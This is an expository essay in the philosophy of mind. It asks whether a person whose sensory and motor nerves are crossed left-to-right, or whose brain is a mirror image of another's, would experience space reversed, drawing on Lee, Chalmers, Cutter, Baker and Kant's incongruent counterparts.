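# Sensorimotor rewiring and the spatial layout of experience

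## What question does the rewiring test ask?

Sensorimotor rewiring is a change in the connections from a creature's senses to its brain and from its brain to its muscles. Philosophers imagine such changes, and scientists have studied some real ones, to find out why the world seems to us to be arranged as it does, for example why a cup looks to be on the left rather than the right. In the central case, the left and right connections are swapped on both the sensory and the motor side, so the two changes together leave the person's behavior the same. The dispute is over whether they also leave the way things look and feel to her the same.

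In a hypothetical case, a woman named Nora has nerves that crossed over in this way before she was born, while her brother Tom's nerves run as most people's do. Signals from the left half of the scene, from Nora's left ear and from the skin of her left arm arrive in her brain where Tom's brain receives signals from the right. Her motor nerves cross too, so the command that would lift Tom's right arm lifts her left. When someone throws a ball to her left side, her brain goes into roughly the state that Tom's would for a ball on his right. It issues the command that would make Tom catch with his right hand, and Nora catches the ball with her left. This assumes that her brain grew up much like other brains despite the crossing, which is a substantial assumption. She learned the words "left" and "right" from her parents and uses them as they do. Nobody, including Nora, has ever noticed anything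 odd.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience* (2019), describes nearly the same case, in which someone fits a newborn baby with devices that reverse every sense and every movement. Reversing vision alone would make the senses conflict immediately, because a person in reversing lenses who tries to move her left arm sees an arm on the right move. Movement has to be reversed too if the reversal is to stay hidden, a condition Geoffrey Lee sets in *The Experience of Left and Right* (2006).

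How does the ball look to Nora? Perhaps it looks to be on the left, just as it would to Tom. Or perhaps it looks to her the way a ball on the right looks to Tom, and her whole experience is a mirror image of his, though she has never had anything to compare it with. Lee explains the second possibility using an exact mirror copy of an apartment, furniture included. If Nora's experience is reversed, walking through the real apartment is for her what walking the mirrored path through the copy would be for Tom. The reversal would extend beyond sight. Turning clockwise would feel to her as turning anticlockwise feels to him, and a ball that struck her left elbow would feel like a ball striking his right one. The plane in which the apartment is reflected doesn't matter, because the resulting copies differ only in orientation and position. The reversed experience would therefore remain consistent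 as she moved about.

Whether an experience is reversed and whether it is mistaken are separate questions. Chalmers judges that the newborn would not suffer a lifelong illusion, but someone can agree and still think things look reversed to the child.

### Behaviour, organisation and experience

Nora and Tom are alike in their behaviour, both in what they do and in what they would do. It is less clear whether they are alike in their functional architecture, which is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inputs, inner states and outputs, regardless of what its parts are made of or where they are. The open question is about their experience. The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the subject who has it. For example, seeing a crimson patch is more similar in phenomenal character to seeing a vermilion patch than to seeing a turquoise one (*Inverted Qualia*,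 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The spatial layout of experience is where things seem to a subject to be (left or right, up or down, near or far) and what shape they seem to have.

Two systems can behave the same way but differ in architecture, meaning their inner organisation. For example, two children asked for seven times eight may both answer fifty-six, though one remembers the answer and the other adds up eight sevens. Systems made of different materials can also share an architecture, as when a brass combination lock and a plastic one have the same pattern of causes and effects.

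How alike the two children are depends on the grain of the description, meaning how detailed it is. They have the same organisation if we describe only the question going in and the right answer coming out, but not if we describe each step in between. The coarsest description of a person lists everyday abilities, such as telling things apart, naming them and finding the way home, and at that grain architecture is hardly more than behaviour. The finest describes single neurons. Lee relies on this range when he argues that two people could be functionally the same in how they classify, discriminate and navigate, yet differ at some deeper level on which their experience depends. A claim that two people are functionally the same is therefore incomplete unless the grain is specified.

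A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. For example, the picture in a newspaper photograph supervenes on its dots of ink, because two prints with exactly the same dots cannot show different pictures. The reverse does not hold, since a printer could shift a few dots without changing what the picture shows. Likewise, if experience supervenes on functional architecture, then two subjects with the same architecture cannot differ in experience. This claim covers possible subjects as well as actual ones, so imagined cases are relevant. A single possible pair of subjects with the same architecture and different experiences would refute it, even if no such pair has ever lived.

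People also disagree about how much of the world to include in B. In *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*, Brian Cutter distinguishes three versions of supervenience. On narrow supervenience, two physical duplicates must have the same experiences, whatever surrounds them. Wide supervenience guarantees this only for duplicates in corresponding positions in duplicate environments. Weak supervenience guarantees it only for subjects who are alike in every physical respect, including their relations to the rest of the universe. The choice matters for Nora because her brain may match Tom's while the ball in front of her is on the opposite side from the one in front of him.

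### From colour to left and right

The best-known test of this kind is the inverted spectrum. In it, two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, and stop at the same traffic lights, but tomatoes give one of them the experience that grass gives the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Locke with the first explicit version, in 1689. In Locke's example, a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and neither man could find out, because each would have learned to attach the usual words to his own ideas.

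Locke's example is flawed, though, because colours do not form a symmetrical set, so a swap would leave traces. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person whose hues had changed places would judge the vivid colours she calls "blue" to be lighter than the ones she calls "yellow". There are more distinguishable steps between blue and red than between yellow and green, so she would also fail to tell apart some bluish reds that other people can. Yellow also turns brown when darkened, while blue stays blue. Such traces might be extremely faint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* explains that "behaviorally detectable" means only that the two people differ in some disposition, such as how they would sort coloured chips, not that anyone could detect the difference in practice.

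Defenders of the argument have replied by imagining different subjects for the experiment. Sydney Shoemaker proposed people who see only in black, white and grey, and Ned Block proposed creatures much like us whose colour space has the right symmetry. Others doubt that a symmetrical colour space is possible. This makes colour an awkward test, because we have to settle a good deal about colour vision before reaching the question about minds.

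Swapping every position with its left-right mirror position preserves all the distances and angles among things, and neither side has anything like the extra lightness of yellow. Lee therefore considers the symmetry of left and right in experience less controversial than that of colour. He finds a hidden reversal of up and down much harder to make sense of, presumably in part because gravity pulls in only one of those two directions.

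The symmetry is not quite perfect. Cutter lists some exceptions: hearts sit on the left, English runs from left to right, screws tighten clockwise, and most people write with the right hand and process language in the left half of the brain. An adult who was reversed overnight would notice, because, as Chalmers points out, her house would seem mirror-reversed and writing would go the wrong way. But most of these exceptions are facts about bodies and surroundings, not about the experience of left and right, and Nora grew up with them, so they don't conflict with any earlier memories. If her brain has the usual preference for one hand, the crossed nerves will have made her left-handed, but that wouldn't make her suspect a reversal. The online essay *Does it feel any different to be reverse chiral life* notes that physics is also asymmetric, but that is a problem for perfect particle-by-particle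 mirror copies of people, and Nora isn't one.

Left and right also differ from colours in being spatial relations rather than sensory qualities, a difference Lee thinks is important. Red seems to belong to the surface of the tomato, and people may be tempted to describe the inverted spectrum as a swap of one inner tint for another. We can't describe a lamp on the left this way, because it is on the left only in relation to someone. This makes the test somewhat less mysterious, but it also means that anyone who believes Nora's experience is reversed must say what it is reversed in relation to.

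### The upside-down picture in the eye

That question came up long before anyone imagined rewired people. The lens of the eye casts an image on the retina that is upside down and reversed left to right. According to Hektoen International (2019), the theorists who studied the eye before Johannes Kepler, including Leonardo da Vinci, assumed that we could not see the world the right way up if the image was inverted. Kepler traced the light to the retina, accepted that the image there was inverted, and left others to explain what happens next.

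Many people still think the brain must turn the picture back. By the same reasoning, Nora would see everything reversed, because her signals cross over and never cross back. Both conclusions depend on a viewer inside the head who sees which way round the picture is.

Descartes had already rejected the idea of an inner viewer in *Optics* (1637). He wrote that we should not think a picture in the brain causes perception by resembling its object, as if there were "other eyes within our brain" to look at it. He compared seeing to the way a blind man feels objects with his arms crossed. The man feels an object on his right with his left hand and an object on his left with his right hand, and he locates both correctly without first having to correct for the crossing.

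Berkeley, in *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision* (1709), explained why the mistake is so tempting. We imagine looking into someone else's eye and seeing both a tiny painted man and the large ground on which the eye's owner stands. The tiny man is on his head relative to the large ground. But the picture also contains a tiny ground, and his feet are beside it. The eye's owner does not see two grounds, so she sees nothing relative to which the man could look inverted. Berkeley also claimed that positions we see and positions we touch cannot be compared at all, but his explanation of the mistake does not depend on this far stronger claim.

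More recent writers also reject the idea of an inner viewer looking at the retinal image. The psychologist Richard Gregory, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Gregory Really Rejects the Homunculus* (2010), observed that an inner eye would have its own image, which would need another eye to see it, and so on forever. Scientific American's *Right-Side Up* adds that the brain holds no replica of the retinal image that it could rotate, only a pattern of nerve impulses. Burge and Burge (2022) say the scientific consensus is that we do not perceive the retinal image, although it affects what we do perceive.

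The crossing of Nora's nerves is not enough to show that she sees things reversed, because we can't infer how things look to her from the orientation of a picture in her head alone. But we also can't conclude that she sees them as Tom does, because the wiring may still matter for some reason that doesn't involve anyone looking at it.

In *The Puzzle of the Retinal Image*, an unpublished manuscript, the psychologist James J. Gibson (1968) reported what he took to be the accepted solution to the puzzle: the connections of the neural image, or the responses its activity leads to, determine conscious perception, and the image itself does not. (Gibson thought the puzzle went deeper and doubted that the retinal image was the right place to start.) Connections and responses suggest different theories of what fixes spatial experience.

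### The two claims

The *behaviour claim* is that two subjects who would behave alike in every situation cannot differ in the spatial layout of their experience. The *architecture claim* is that two subjects with the same functional architecture, at some stated level of detail, cannot differ in that layout.

The behaviour claim is stronger because it implies the architecture claim, but the architecture claim does not imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, given the same basic laws of nature, creatures that differ in behaviour must also differ in functional organisation, though creatures that differ in organisation may still behave alike. Two subjects with the same architecture therefore behave alike, so if the behaviour claim is true, their experience has the same layout, as the architecture claim asserts. A pair with matching behaviour and different experiences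 would refute the behaviour claim, but it would refute the architecture claim only if their architectures also matched.

Suppose that answering "fifty-six" feels different to the child who remembers and to the child who adds. Then behaviour does not determine what doing sums feels like. But the children's inner steps differ too, and that may account for the difference in feeling. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor made a similar point about theories of mind in 1972. Behaviourism, the view that the mind is nothing more than behaviour, rules out a hidden inversion, but functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects, allows one if the two people differ somewhere in their inner organisation.

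The same is true of grain. If having the same everyday abilities were enough to determine spatial layout, then matching neuron by neuron would be enough too, since people who match at the fine grain also match at the coarse one. Refuting the coarse version does not refute the fine one. However, the claim rules out less as the grain gets finer. At the level of neurons, it rules out only that two people with almost identically organised brains could differ in how things seem arranged to them.

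David Baker (2012) opens his discussion in *"The Experience of Left and Right" Meets the Physics of Left and Right* with a functional duplicate of himself who experiences as right-handed everything that Baker experiences as left-handed. Refuting the architecture claim would require such a duplicate to be possible, and being able to imagine one does not show that it is. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine gold with an atomic number other than 79, but such gold is impossible. If imagining were enough, an imagined duplicate with no experience at all would refute the claim more simply, without bringing in left and right. Rewiring is attractive because it specifies which nerves go where, so that one has to argue from the wiring to how things seem instead of just stipulating a reversed experience.

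Nora's case counts against the behaviour claim only if there is good reason, beyond the crossing itself, to think that her experience is reversed. It counts against the architecture claim only if her organisation is also the same as Tom's. Their organisation may well be the same inside the head, but it differs if we include causes and effects that extend to the ball and the hand, because a ball on the left produces in Nora the inner state that a ball on the right produces in Tom.

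## How can the wiring change while behaviour stays the same?

Nora's case assumes that every nerve into and out of a person's brain can cross over without changing what the person does. This is false for many systems. Whether it holds depends on what lies between the senses and the muscles, and a little algebra gives the exact condition.

### The condition on the core

We can divide a creature into three parts. The sensors, s, turn a scene into signals, the core, f, turns the signals into commands, and the motors, m, turn the commands into movements. Behaviour is then m·f·s, which we read from right to left because the sensors act first. The operation R swaps every signal or command on the left with its counterpart on the right. Doing R twice restores the original arrangement, so R is its own inverse.

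Crossing the nerves at both ends inserts R before and after the core, so behaviour becomes m·R·f·R·s. If the core itself is unchanged, the creature behaves as before if R·f·R = f. This condition is also necessary if every pattern of signals can occur and every difference in commands shows up in movement. Applying R to both sides gives the equivalent condition f·R = R·f. A core that meets it is equivariant under reflection, which means that reflecting its input only reflects its output. If a lamp on the left makes the core command a left turn, a lamp in the mirror position must make it command an equally sharp right turn.

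Replacing the core f with its mirror image, R·f·R, also preserves behaviour, whatever f is. Behaviour is then m·R·(R·f·R)·R·s, and the neighbouring Rs cancel in pairs, leaving m·f·s.

Crossing only the senses does not preserve behaviour, even when the core is equivariant. m·f·R·s then equals m·R·f·s, so the creature makes the mirror image of each correct movement, such as reaching right for a cup on its left. A core with a memory must also start in a state that favours neither side, since a habit or memory tied to one side can make its later responses lopsided.

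### A vehicle that seeks light

A small vehicle has a light sensor and a wheel on each side. Each wheel's speed is a weighted sum of the two sensor readings. The weights are [[0,1],[1,0]], where the rows are the left and right wheels and the columns are the left and right sensors, so the right sensor drives the left wheel and the left sensor drives the right wheel. A lamp on the left therefore speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp.

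Swapping the two sensor leads with each other, and the two motor leads with each other, leaves the vehicle's movement unchanged. The left sensor's signal now enters the core where the right sensor's used to enter, so it leaves through the output that used to drive the left wheel. That output is now connected to the right wheel, so the left sensor still drives the right wheel.

With the weights [[0.2,1],[0.8,0.2]], the swap changes the vehicle's behaviour. When light falls on the left sensor alone, the input is (1, 0) and the wheels originally run at (0.2, 0.8). After the swap, the core receives (0, 1) and produces (1, 0.2), which the crossed motor leads deliver as (0.2, 1), so the vehicle turns left more sharply. It turns right less sharply, because light on the right sensor alone now gives (0.8, 0.2) instead of (1, 0.2). In general, weights [[a,b],[c,d]] give the same behaviour after the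 swap only if a = d and b = c. We can restore the old behaviour by fitting the mirrored core [[0.2,0.8],[1,0.2]], which returns the wheel speeds for light on the left sensor to (0.2, 0.8).

Measuring the wheel speeds would reveal differences between these versions that recording only whether the vehicle turned towards the lamp would miss. Whether two versions show "the same behaviour" therefore depends on the grain, or level of detail, at which we describe them, as does whether they have "the same organisation".

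A core can also be equivariant as a whole and lopsided inside. Suppose that in the first vehicle one sensor's signal passes straight through the core, while the other's passes through an amplifier that doubles it and then through a second that halves it. The overall weights are still [[0,1],[1,0]], so crossing the leads leaves the wheel speeds alone. But light on the left now takes the route that light on the right used to take. The behaviour is the same and the inner steps are different, as they were for the two children who multiplied seven by eight. If the two routes had been alike, the crossing would have changed nothing of interest, because each part would simply have taken over the job of its opposite number. (In an artificial neural network, the units between input and output may have to change places for the two sides to match.)

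### Why every sense must cross

Equivariance concerns all of a core's inputs together. If only some of them are reflected, equivariance does not determine what will happen.

Suppose the first vehicle also has a gyroscope, which measures turning. For each unit of left turn, the core adds 0.2 to the left wheel's speed and subtracts 0.2 from the right wheel's, which keeps the vehicle from turning too sharply. With light on the left sensor and one unit of left turn, the wheels run at (0.2, 0.8). If we cross the light sensors and the motors but leave the gyroscope as it is, the core computes (1, 0) from the light and corrects it to (1.2, -0.2). The crossed leads then deliver (-0.2, 1.2) to the wheels, so the correction makes the turn sharper instead of gentler. To preserve the behaviour, we also have to change the sign of the gyroscope's reading.

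People depend on similar loops. The balance organs of the inner ear register turning and tilting, and receptors in the muscles and joints register the position of the limbs. Suppose Nora's sight and muscles were crossed but her balance was not. If she stumbled to the left, her brain would send the usual command for her left leg to push. The crossed nerves would carry it to her right leg, and she would fall. Sensations of movement must be crossed too, so that when Nora's left arm rises, they arrive where Tom's brain receives those from his right arm. Lee extends the reversal to hearing and taste, using the examples of bells pealing on one side and a bitter crystal dissolving on one side of the tongue.

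For vision, the signal from each point on one retina has to go where the signal from the mirror-image point on the other retina would normally go. Exchanging the two optic nerves would not be enough, because each eye sees both halves of the scene. Reversing the picture in each eye without also exchanging the eyes' signals would reverse the small differences between the two pictures that help people judge depth. The commands that move the eyes also have to cross.

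A creature might also carry information about left and right in a form that swapping its nerves would not reverse. Baker imagines a flat creature called Triangle Man, who has a symmetrical brain and lopsided eyes. A sign reading "MIT" gives his brain a positive charge and a sign reading "TIM" gives it a negative one, and the signal can travel along a single nerve in the middle. Swapping the nerves on his left and right would not affect this signal, which could be reversed only by reversing the charge. Triangle Man can also tell the two signs apart because his eyes are lopsided, so a symmetrical brain does not guarantee symmetrical behaviour.

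### Where people fail the condition

Speech shows how demanding equivariance is. The mouth lies on the body's midline, and the mirror image of someone saying "dee" is still someone saying "dee", so R leaves spoken words unchanged. An equivariant core must therefore give the same spoken answer to a scene and to its mirror image.

*Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* (2018), a paper from the University of Auckland's School of Psychology, derives this result from a thought experiment about a perfectly symmetrical person in front of a mirror. Suppose he says "dee" to a d and "bee" to a b. His reflection looks exactly like him, but it shows him saying "dee" to a b. He can't respond to a b with both "bee" and "dee", so he can't name the letters consistently. He could still point to the round side of either letter. Lee's symmetrical subject, Simon, has similar abilities.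 He walks the right way to reach an object on either side, but he can't say which side it is on. He could probably notice that a second sign was the reverse of the first, because he could compare the two. Baker adds that a paper cut on one hand would give Simon a reference point.

No ordinary adult is like this. If someone crossed all of Tom's nerves overnight and then threw a ball to his left, he would catch it with his left hand and say that it had come from the right. Nora avoids this mistake only because she learned to speak after her nerves had crossed. Her brain attached "left" to the kind of inner state that Tom's brain attached to "right". Her brain is therefore "unchanged" in its inborn plan, but its connections between sides and words must be the mirror image of Tom's.

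People are lopsided in several other ways:

- *Handedness.* The core controls one hand more skilfully than the other. A right-handed tennis player would find after the crossing that her practised forehand had moved to her left arm, though the muscles there might not be up to it.
- *Specialised brain areas.* Besides the usual left-sided bias for language, people who can read have an area low on the left that specialises in written words, while the matching area on the right specialises in faces.
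- *Reading and writing.* Letters such as b and d differ only in which way they face.
- *Remembered places and people.* A familiar kitchen has its sink on one side. Baker points out that a person's mirror copy would misremember which of his friends were left-handed.
- *Internal organs.* The heart has no partner on the other side for R to exchange it with.

These break the condition in different ways. Handedness and specialised areas are asymmetries of the core, although some develop late. According to *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, the left-sided specialisation for written words appears only as children learn to read. Scripts and kitchens are outside Nora and matter only through what she has learned about them. According to Chalmers, an adult with a fairly symmetrical body who was reversed in an unfamiliar place might not notice for a long time. The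 heart is part of the body, but it probably does little to guide behaviour. The blog post *how do we tell left versus right* (2022) mentions the side of the heartbeat as a possible cue, but observes that people told to turn right just know which way to go.

Some evidence suggests that human brains are close to equivariant outside reading and speech. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* describes a 1970 experiment in which people saw 2,500 pictures and later recognised them remarkably well, but were just as likely to call a picture familiar when it was reversed. Children commonly confuse b and d between the ages of three and seven, and people with weaker handedness confuse left and right more often. In brain-imaging studies, earlier stages of visual processing distinguished an object from its mirror image, while later stages concerned with recognition treated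 the two alike. We would expect these results from a nearly symmetrical system that has to learn to tell mirror images apart. They don't show that crossing an adult's nerves would go unnoticed, because a nearly symmetrical core can still have many lopsided memories.

### Could up and down be exchanged instead?

R works because most things on the left of the body have a counterpart on the right. The head has no counterpart below and the feet have none above, so it isn't clear which nerves we should exchange to swap up and down. The surroundings don't help either. *How do we tell left versus right* notes that the feet and falling objects show which way is down, while nothing so general marks the left.

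Someone might avoid this problem by describing the reversed experience directly, without saying how to wire it up. For example, a person's whole experience might be upside down, including what she sees, how her body feels and which way gravity seems to pull. Lee remarks in a footnote that, on at least one interpretation, up-down inversion is the same as left-right inversion. The geometry of his mirrored apartment explains why. If x is measured to the right, y ahead and z upwards, reflecting the apartment in its floor takes each point (x, y, z) to (x, y, -z). A half turn about the front-to-back axis changes the signs of x and z, so each point ends up at (-x, y, z), as it would in an ordinary left-right reflection.

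An up-down inversion of everything is therefore a left-right inversion plus a half turn of everything. The half turn leaves no part of the experience upside down relative to any other, so only the left-right reversal remains. Her feet still feel as if they are on the floor she sees, and dropped cups still seem to fall towards it. If we instead kept something fixed, such as the felt pull of gravity, and turned the rest over, cups would seem to fall the wrong way and she could easily notice. This is a good reason to doubt that an undetectable up-down inversion is a separate case from a left-right one.

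### Four reversed subjects

Philosophers have built their reversed subjects in different ways, and it is easy to confuse them.

Nora, the *unchanged-brain case*, has an ordinary brain in an ordinary body, and her sensory and motor nerves cross. The *mirror twin* is a whole person built as another's mirror image, with no extra crossing. Lee calls the original Lefty and the twin Righty. He requires them to be mirror images only while Lefty's eyes are closed, just before they look at the same room. Once they look, their brains are no longer mirror images, because the room has not been reflected.

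Lee builds the *mirrored-brain case* by crossing every nerve between Righty's brain and the surface of his body, so that the nerve that used to come from the left thumb-tip now comes from the right one. Lee calls the result "doctored Righty". Righty's heart is on the right and stays there after the operation. Chalmers describes a cleaner version, which puts the mirrored brain into an ordinary body.

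Chalmers's *Mirror Earth* reverses the surroundings too. Its people live in a mirror image of our environment and wear devices from birth that reverse all their senses and movements. The two reversals cancel before the signals reach the brain, so a Mirror Earth brain can receive the same signals as an Earth brain even if its core is very lopsided. It can also learn the same things, because the people around it use the word "left" for the side that we call right. Chalmers allows for some differences, such as when a surgeon bypasses the devices by touching the brain directly. Cutter instead uses the name "Mirror Earth" for a perfectly mirrored planet whose inhabitants are mirror twins with no crossed nerves.

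| Subject | Brain | Sensory and motor connections | Body | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person (Tom) | ordinary | usual | ordinary | ordinary |
| Unchanged-brain case (Nora) | ordinary | crossed | ordinary | ordinary |
| Mirrored-brain case | mirrored | crossed | ordinary | ordinary |
| Mirror twin | mirrored | usual, mirrored with the body | mirrored | ordinary |
| Mirror Earth (Chalmers) | ordinary | crossed | mirrored, if the reversal is exact | mirrored |

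### Which of them share an organisation?

Suppose a cell on the right side of Tom's brain responds to touch on his left hand. In his mirror twin, the matching cell is on the left side of the brain and responds to the right hand. In the unchanged-brain case, the cell is still on the right side of the brain, but the crossing connects it to the right hand. This cell and the twin's are in different places but do the same job. Since this is true of every cell, the unchanged-brain case has the same organisation as the mirror twin.

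In the mirrored-brain case, the matching cell is on the left side of the brain. Without the crossing, it would respond to the right hand. With the crossing, it responds to the left hand, so it does exactly what Tom's cell does, and the mirrored-brain case has the same organisation as an ordinary person.

The algebra gives the same result. We can work out what a mirror twin will do by reflecting the scene, letting the original respond, and then reflecting the response. For a body with matching sides, this gives m·R·f·R·s, which is also the formula for the unchanged-brain case. The mirrored-brain case gives m·f·s, which is the formula for Tom.

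The subjects' mistakes follow the same pattern. A newly made mirror twin would be as puzzled by her own house and by print as an adult whose nerves had just been crossed. But a person with both a mirrored copy of Tom's brain and crossed nerves would read, write and find the sink as Tom does, because a mirrored core preserves behaviour however lopsided the original was.

Lee reaches the second pairing in a different way. He borrows a thought experiment from Ned Block and Arnold Zuboff, in which someone removes a person's brain cells one at a time and fits them with tiny radio transmitters, so that each cell still fires exactly when it would have, wherever it is placed. Lee argues that doing this to Lefty and to doctored Righty would produce two identical networks of transmitters, with identical links to their bodies.

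The first pairing is inexact because Nora's heart is on the left and a mirror twin's is on the right. Their organisations match only if we ignore such differences or imagine bodies without them. The second pairing avoids this mismatch when the mirrored brain sits in an ordinary body.

Both pairings also depend on keeping track of which side of the body each signal comes from and goes to. Cutter notes that a functional description may mention stimulation "in the left eye" or just "in an eye", and lifting a right hand or just a hand. If we leave out the sides, Nora and Tom may count as having the same organisation after all, and so may everyone in the table. If we include them, the mirrored-brain case still has the same organisation as Tom, and their brains differ only in how the parts are arranged in space.

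## Would a person with a mirror-image brain see left and right reversed?

The person in the mirrored-brain case has the same organisation as Tom, and her brain differs from his only as a left glove differs from a right one. Whether this difference could affect how things look to her depends on what sort of difference it is, which philosophers have disagreed about since Kant.

### What makes a glove left-handed?

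*Absolutism* is the view that each glove has a handedness of its own, which it would keep even if nothing else existed. *Relationism* is the view that a left and a right glove differ only in that neither can be turned or moved to fill exactly the space the other fills. In *How to Be a Relationalist*, Dasgupta (2020) describes the relationist's fundamental facts about handedness as facts about which hands are congruent (match) and which are incongruent. Absolutism is closer to common sense. Parsons (2007) observes in *The shapes of incongruent counterparts* that people ordinarily think of a hand's shape as belonging to the hand itself, and arguably of its handedness as part of its shape.

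In a 1768 essay, Kant imagined a universe that contains a single hand. He thought it would have to be either a left or a right hand, even with no other hand to compare it with. *The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* (2026) explains that Kant inferred from pairs of equal but unmatched bodies that space exists independently of the things in it, and that he returned to the subject in 1783. Baker points out that Kant was neither an absolutist nor a relationist in the senses above. Kant thought a hand is left or right because of its relation to space as a whole, not because of a property of the hand alone or its relation to other hands.

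Relationists deny that the lone hand would be either left or right. The distances and angles among its parts are the same as in its mirror image, so nothing within the hand makes it left or right. Cutter adds an argument from geometry. We can't make a flat b on a table top match a d by sliding it around, but we can by picking it up and turning it over. In a space with four dimensions, we could turn over a left hand in the same way and make it match a right one. Turning an object over doesn't change what it is like in itself, and the number of dimensions in the space around a hand isn't a feature of the hand. The two hands must therefore be alike in themselves.

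The argument doesn't depend on a fourth dimension, because some possible three-dimensional spaces have a twist similar to that of a Möbius strip. A Möbius strip is a band with a half twist, and a flat b that slides once around it comes back as a d. In the same way, a left hand that went on a long enough trip through one of these spaces would come back as a right hand without changing shape along the way, even though any small region of the space could be just like the space in an ordinary room.

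According to Cutter, Parsons replies that hands in a twisted space have a third kind of shape, which is neither left nor right. Cutter asks us to imagine one of these hands occupying the same place as an ordinary right hand. If both go on the long trip together, the twisted-space hand will match a left hand when it gets back. But the right hand has been in the same place as the twisted-space hand throughout, so it must match a left hand too. An absolutist could insist that the two kinds of hand can't exist in the same universe, but the only obvious reason to believe this is a wish to save absolutism.

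### Lee's argument about the mirror twin

Lee argues that if relationism is true, Tom's mirror twin would see the world reversed. The twin is a mirror-image copy of Tom's whole body, with no crossed nerves, made while Tom's eyes are closed.

Lee introduces the idea with imaginary creatures whose heads are red on the left and white on the right. When one looks at a scene, an image of the scene appears on its forehead, and its experience depends on which things land on the red part and which on the white. With a bed on the left and a kite on the right, the bed lands on red and the kite on white. If we reversed the scene, the kite would land on red and the bed on white.

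A mirror twin of this creature has a head that is red on the right. When the twin looks at the original scene, the bed lands on white and the kite on red, just as they would if the first creature looked at the reversed scene. The two foreheads would still be mirror images, but a relationist doesn't count that as a physical difference. The twin therefore experiences the original scene as the first creature would experience the reversed one.

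To apply this to people, Lee compares three situations. In each of them someone has just opened his or her eyes in front of a sign:

- *The world reversed.* Tom looks at a sign that reads "TIM", and everything else in the universe around him is also the mirror image of how it actually is.
- *Tom reversed.* Tom's mirror twin looks at a sign that reads "MIT", in the universe as it actually is.
- *Nothing reversed.* Tom looks at the "MIT" sign in the universe as it actually is.

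The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the scene in front of Tom had been the mirror image of what it is, his experience would have been reversed. Lee illustrates this with the mirrored apartment, which would plainly look different to Tom from the real one.
2. If relationism is true, there is no physical difference between reversing the world around Tom and reversing Tom. Each situation is the mirror image of the other, and they contain the same matches and mismatches.
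3. Experience supervenes on the physical state of the whole universe, so there can't be a difference in experience without a physical difference somewhere.
4. The twin looking at "MIT" therefore has the same experience as Tom would have looking at "TIM" in the reversed world.
5. By step 1, this is the reverse of the experience that Tom has when he looks at "MIT".

Step 3 assumes little, because it allows experience to depend on anything physical, even distant stars. An absolutist can also accept the argument if he thinks absolute handedness makes no difference to experience. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 1, which Lee treats as obvious.

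The twin would differ from Tom at first, because she would find print and familiar rooms strange. Lee expects her to learn to read and get used to the rooms, but still see everything reversed. He points out that people who can't remember how to unlock their own front door may still see left and right normally, so such skills don't seem to give experience its orientation.

### What changes if handedness is absolute

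An absolutist who thinks that handedness affects experience will reject step 4. On this view, reversing a whole situation, including the person in it, reverses the experience. The twin's experience of "MIT" is therefore the reverse of the experience Tom would have looking at "TIM" in the reversed world. Tom's experience of "TIM" would already be the reverse of his ordinary one, so the two reversals cancel and the twin sees "MIT" just as Tom does.

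In the mirrored-brain case, by contrast, the nerves cross to compensate, so when the person and Tom look at the same sign, her brain goes into the exact mirror image of the state Tom's brain is in. If experience depends only on the brain, and the brain's absolute handedness affects experience, she sees things reversed. A relationist who agrees that experience depends only on the brain would say that she sees things as Tom does, because on the relationist view the two brains are physically alike.

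Lee does not discuss the unchanged-brain case, but we can work out what follows for Nora. When a ball is on her left, her brain is in the same state as Tom's when a ball is on his right. The two states have the same handedness, so if experience depends only on the brain, Nora's is reversed whether or not handedness is absolute.

| View | Mirror twin | Mirrored-brain case | Unchanged-brain case (Nora) |
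|---|---|---|---|
| Handedness is only relational, and experience depends only on the brain | reversed | not reversed | reversed |
| Absolute handedness affects experience, and experience depends only on the brain | not reversed | reversed | reversed |
| Absolute handedness affects experience, and so do the person's surroundings | not reversed | probably not reversed | probably not reversed |

The last row is marked "probably" because the answer depends on how surroundings affect experience. On the version Lee describes, seeing something as on the left feels the way it does because the experience represents it as on the left. All four people see the same ball correctly, so it looks the same to all of them. If handedness is relational and surroundings matter, Lee's argument still implies that the mirror twin's experience is reversed, but it doesn't settle the two cases with crossed nerves.

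Lee finds it odd to suppose that surroundings matter in this way. If they did, two people could be in the same brain state and both see accurately, yet things could feel different to them. He thinks that would be a remarkable discovery, since we normally assume that matching signals to matching brains are enough for matching experiences.

He also doubts that absolute handedness could affect experience. Nobody expects things to look different if the whole universe, with everyone in it, rotates 180 degrees. The mathematician August Möbius showed that reflection is also a rotation, through a higher dimension. If rotating everything in the ordinary way wouldn't change anyone's experience, it's hard to see why rotating it through an extra dimension would. The thought experiment with the radio-linked brain cells also counts against the idea that the arrangement of the brain's parts matters.

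### The trouble with symmetrical Simon

Relationism has an awkward consequence of its own. In Lee's example, Simon's body and brain are perfectly symmetrical until he opens his eyes. If he is looking at "MIT", the mirror image of the whole situation is Simon looking at "TIM". For a relationist, the two situations are physically the same, so by step 3 Simon has the same experience in both.

Tom avoids this because he is lopsided. The M is on the same side as the half of his brain that mainly handles language when he looks at "MIT", and on the other side when he looks at "TIM". The two cases are not mirror images of each other, so even a relationist can say that they differ physically. Simon is symmetrical, so no feature of him is nearer to the M in one case than in the other.

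Lee therefore concludes that if relationism is true, and a room and its mirror image look different to you, your brain must have been asymmetrical before you looked. This is surprising because it apparently means you could learn something about your brain's shape without examining it.

Simon's experience is hard to imagine. It would not be like our experience of a symmetrical scene, such as a plain doorway seen from straight ahead. Lee compares Simon to a person who can't tell red from green. To such a person, tomatoes and grass probably look neither red nor green, because the experience is less specific than ours. Perhaps Simon's experience is likewise less specific about left and right. Lee suggests imagining two visual fields at once, facing opposite ways, but only as an approximation.

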